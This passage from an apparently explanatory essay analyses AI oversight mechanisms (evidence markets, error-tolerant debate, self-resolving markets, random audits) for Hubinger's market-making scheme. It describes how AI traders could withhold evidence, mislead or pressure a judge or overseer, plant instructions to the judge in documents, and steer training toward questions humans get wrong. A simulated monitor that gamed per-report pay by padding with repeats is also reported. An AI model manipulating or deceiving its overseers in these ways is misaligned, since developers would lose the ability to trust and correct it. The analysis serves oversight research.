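The randomness reduces the gain from selective disclosure. Suppose a trader has bet on model A and holds ten questions that only model B gets right. If she submits them, the 200 items will split evenly, 100 for each model. If she withholds them, ten other items will take their place. At most, all ten will favor A, making the split 110 to 90. That split raises A's chance of winning from 50% to 55% when τ is 0.5, but only to 50.5% when τ is 5.

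In general, a trader who holds |*E*| items can shift her own forecast of the settlement by at most |*E*|/(τ*K*) by withholding some of them. This limit adds up the changes for all the possible winners, so with two models, each one's chance changes by at most half as much. A higher temperature gives more protection but makes the result less dependent on the evidence:

| Temperature τ | Limit for a trader with 10 of 200 items | Limit for a trader with all 200 | Chance that a score of 0.8 beats a score of 0.2 |
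|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 2 (no real limit) | 77% |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 53% |
| 100 | 0.0005 | 0.01 | 50.1% |

Hossain and colleagues think the loss of sharpness matters less than it seems. Whoever set up the market can ignore the random draw and read the scores directly, because the draw is needed only to decide who gets paid. This works if the traders have submitted all their evidence.

The guarantee suits a crowd of traders who each hold a few items. In market making, a single Adv supplies all the arguments, so the relevant column is the one for a trader with all 200 items. Keeping that trader's shift to 0.01 would require a temperature of 100, at which the payments barely depend on the evidence.

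The guarantee also looks weaker when measured in money than in probabilities. Suppose the scale of the payments, β, starts at $100, so the sponsor can lose at most $69 on a market with two possible winners. For a trader with 10 of the 200 items, the paper's limit on the extra profit from withholding is about $4.70 at a temperature of 5. At a temperature of 0.5, the limit is about $101, which is too high to constrain the trader much.

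An evidence market has one clear advantage over Hubinger's scheme in that it pays for evidence even when the price doesn't move. The scale β shrinks as the evidence improves. If the price is 50% and a trader submits items that lower β from $100 to $95, she earns $5 × ln 2, or $3.47, whichever model wins. At a price of 90%, she would earn $1.63 on average. In Hubinger's scheme, Adv would earn nothing for evidence that only confirmed M's current price.

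The limit on withholding assumes that nobody fabricates or alters an item. For test questions, a computer can run both models and record which one answers correctly. But on a question such as whether the water plant causes cancer, somebody has to decide whether each item is genuine, relevant and new, and which side it supports. Hossain and colleagues propose a language model as the judge of what to admit. Anyone who disagrees with a ruling can stake money and write a counterargument. If the judge reverses the ruling, the challenger gets the stake back with a small reward, and otherwise loses it. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that the market still depends on this one judge. This gives traders a reason to persuade the judge instead of the overseer.

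Counting true items can mislead too. In the water plant example, the doubled cancer rate and the figures for each age group would count as one item each, although the age-group figures explain away the doubled rate. Ten papers that rest on one shared assumption would count as ten items unless the judge noticed the overlap.

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Market Is the Reward*, simulated the effect of paying for evidence by quantity in a market. Each simulated world had up to 60 contracts and a monitor that gathered evidence. When the monitor was paid for every report instead of only for new evidence, it filled the record with repeats, and the average number of wrongly settled contracts rose from 0.80 to 2.22 per world. The paper also warns that interested traders may publish misleading evidence or plant instructions to the judge in documents, and recommends keeping trading separate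 from judging.

### Allowing for wrong answers from the human

Even an overseer who only considers small questions she can answer will get some wrong. In his 2025 post for the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Geoffrey Irving suggested a way for debate to tolerate such errors. He assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction, ε, of questions, but that nobody knows which ones.

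In his protocol, Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob tries to defeat her. Their debate is reduced to small questions that a human answers. Bob chooses up to an ε-fraction of the questions and can replace the human's answer to any of them with any answer he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, then in equilibrium Alice can win if and only if she has an argument that is robust to an ε-fraction of errors. A false claim that depends on the human's mistakes should therefore fail, because Bob can use his replacements to correct them.

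Suppose Alice claims that most of a hospital's 1,000 patients improved, and the human reads each record to decide whether that patient did. If ε is 5% of these records, Bob can change 50 answers. If the human counts 600 patients who improved, Bob can reduce that to 550, and Alice still wins. But if the human counts 530, Bob can reduce that to 480, and Alice loses even if the human read every record correctly. A claim that *every* patient improved would fail after a single change. Prover-estimator debate also rejects true claims that depend on every step being right.

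The result depends on which questions the 5% refers to. If it refers to a million questions that people ordinarily ask, including these 1,000, Bob can change 50,000 answers. That is enough to rewrite every record, so Alice can't establish anything about the hospital. If it refers only to the questions that come up in debates, Bob can change far fewer answers. But the human may be wrong on much more than 5% of those questions, because the debaters may have learned to steer toward questions the human gets wrong.

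Irving himself notes that trained debaters might concentrate on strange questions that nearly all fall within a small fraction of the ordinary ones, so a low error rate on ordinary questions doesn't make the protocol safe. Developers can see which questions trained debaters ask, but they still have to assume a limit on how often people answer them incorrectly. Bowkis and colleagues warn that training can concentrate mistakes where reviewers are least likely to catch them, so an estimate made before training would probably be too low. Careful checking won't necessarily keep the error rate low either, judging by the freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' study.

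Wei Dai asked how anyone could choose ε by experiment when many important questions have no known answers to compare with. Irving replied that for some questions, developers could get more accurate answers by paying for larger teams, more expertise and more time, and then estimate how often the usual human is wrong. This also requires knowing which questions to sample from. He suggested that otherwise they could raise ε until the system stops making progress on its task, such as safety research, and then lower it slightly. Irving admitted that this wasn't a great option. It sets ε by how much caution still allows progress, which may have little to do with how often people are wrong.

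Wei Dai's other objection applies even if the human never makes a mistake. He imagined replacing the human with an infallible oracle that knows whether any computer program will eventually stop. Alice and Bob debate whether one program stops, and Bob can change the oracle's answers for a fraction ε of all possible programs. The programs that could help settle the question are such a tiny part of the total that Bob can change the answers for all of them. Alice then loses unless she can prove her claim without the oracle. The hospital example has the same problem when ε covers a million questions.

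This objection assumes that Bob chooses his set after hearing the question under debate, as he does in the version Irving suggests for practical use. The full set would be too large to write down, so the debate starts with a question and a frozen copy of Bob, called Cliff. Whenever a smaller question comes up, Cliff decides whether Bob may change the answer. The developers can test Cliff on a sample of questions to check that it doesn't allow too many changes. But Cliff would have to work out a great deal in advance, and Irving wasn't sure how to avoid that.

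Irving designed the protocol for debate, so any use in market making is speculative. Hubinger's overseer gives one verdict after reading everything, so the developers would first have to split it into parts, as the rule for sums does, to have small answers to change. They would also have to decide who plays Bob. Adv earns rewards for moving the price in either direction, so it could use the changes against true claims as well as false ones. M might then have to give a range, such as 55% to 65% for the share of patients who improved. A misleading argument would no longer benefit Adv if it affected only a few of the overseer's answers, but Adv could still gain by misleading her on more than ε of them.

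### Settling on a later trader's report

One way to keep Adv from targeting the overseer is to use a market without one. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a market in which traders arrive one at a time. Each has some private information, sees the earlier reports and reports a probability. After every report, the market closes with a small fixed probability. When it closes, it pays most traders according to how well they predicted the last report. The formula is the same one that Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh use to pay for contributions in hindsight, with the last report in place of the evaluator's final belief. The last few traders get a flat fee, because nobody comes far enough after them to judge their reports.

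An example in the paper shows that the gap between a trader's report and the final report must be long enough to keep her from profiting by misreporting. The price starts at 0.50, and the first trader's information gives her a estimate of 0.49. Only one trader follows her, and he knows almost nothing. She earns almost nothing by reporting 0.49. If she reports 0.99, he assumes she has strong evidence and also reports about 0.99, which earns her about 0.64.

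Now suppose twenty more traders report before the market closes, and each has an independent clue that is right 75% of the time. Together they know enough to overturn most false reports. If the first trader reports 0.99, she now loses about 1.45 on average, so she does better by reporting honestly. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium when enough traders with independent clues come between each paid trader and the last one. They assume that traders update by Bayes' rule and start from the same beliefs.

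Copies of one AI model are unlikely to have independent clues. Twenty copies would be hardly more useful than the ten in the betting experiments, which were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Bowkis and colleagues also think shared weights and training data may make AI systems' outputs more alike than people's.

Honest reporting is only one of the possible equilibria. If every trader expects the others to repeat a price of 0.70 regardless of what they know, nobody gains by reporting anything else. Srinivasan and colleagues make this less attractive by paying nothing to traders who only repeat the previous price, but can't rule it out. In another equilibrium, all traders could swap the meanings of "yes" and "no".

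*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) argues that the design is closer to peer prediction, which pays people according to how their reports compare with others', than to an ordinary market. It also discusses a market on whether scientific results would replicate. The replications took longer than expected, so the researchers paid traders according to the final prices. Those prices correctly predicted 75% of the outcomes. But the traders had expected to be paid according to the real results, so this doesn't show that traders would be as accurate if they knew only the final price mattered. Srinivasan and colleagues hadn't tested their own design, and they call such tests the most important next step.

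They mention that a market could instead end with several trusted traders. For AI oversight, these would presumably be human experts, whose judgment would again settle the market. Even without a human settling the market, a trader who could send arguments with her reports would have a reason to persuade later traders if the final one could be fooled.

### Checking a random share of questions

*Scaling prediction markets with meta-markets* (Dentosal, 2024) describes an idea from the economist Robin Hanson for courts with too many cases. A prediction market forecasts how the court would rule on each case. The court hears only a random sample, weighted toward uncertain cases, and the rest settle at the forecast. Dentosal suggests using arbitrators in the same way to check the settlement of ordinary prediction markets.

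In market making, M could forecast what a thorough investigation would find, and investigators could examine a random share of the questions. Nora ended at 0.80 on whether the water plant causes cancer. Suppose a team of epidemiologists would end at 0.10. If investigators settle 10% of such questions and Nora settles the rest, M's best price is 0.73, so most of the profit from misleading her remains. If M learns only from the investigated questions, its best price is 0.10, however small their share.

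The share of questions that investigators examine affects how much M can learn. If M trained on 56,000 questions, roughly the number of conversations used to build the predictor in the political experiments, and investigators examined 1% of them, M would have only 560 results to learn from. Settling the rest at M's own forecast wouldn't help, because that would only train M to predict what it already predicts.

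Checking uncertain questions more often saves money, but it means that an argument that makes M wrongly confident also makes an investigation less likely. If the chance of an investigation is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is M's price, a question priced at 0.50 is about 25 times as likely to be investigated as one priced at 0.99. Choosing questions purely at random would fix this, but investigators would spend much of their time confirming easy answers.

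Dentosal wondered whether people who lost money in the original market would try to overturn its settlement in the second one. The post cites Hanson's argument that such attempts attract better-informed traders, who profit by pushing the price back. Hanson's argument applies only to attempts to move the price. Traders could also pressure the arbitrators, as the Polymarket bettors did with Fabian. In market making, Adv could profit by misleading the investigators if they read its arguments. The investigators could work from the original evidence instead, but then they might miss something that only Adv had noticed.

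Thorough investigators should be harder to mislead than one overseer with a transcript, so this rule probably reduces the profit from persuasion wherever an investigation is possible. Some questions would be too hard for any investigation the developers could run. On those, M might forecast what an ideal investigation would find, or only what would convince the investigators. If the investigators got all the checked questions right, the two forecasts would be the same on those questions, so the developers couldn't use them to tell which one M was making.
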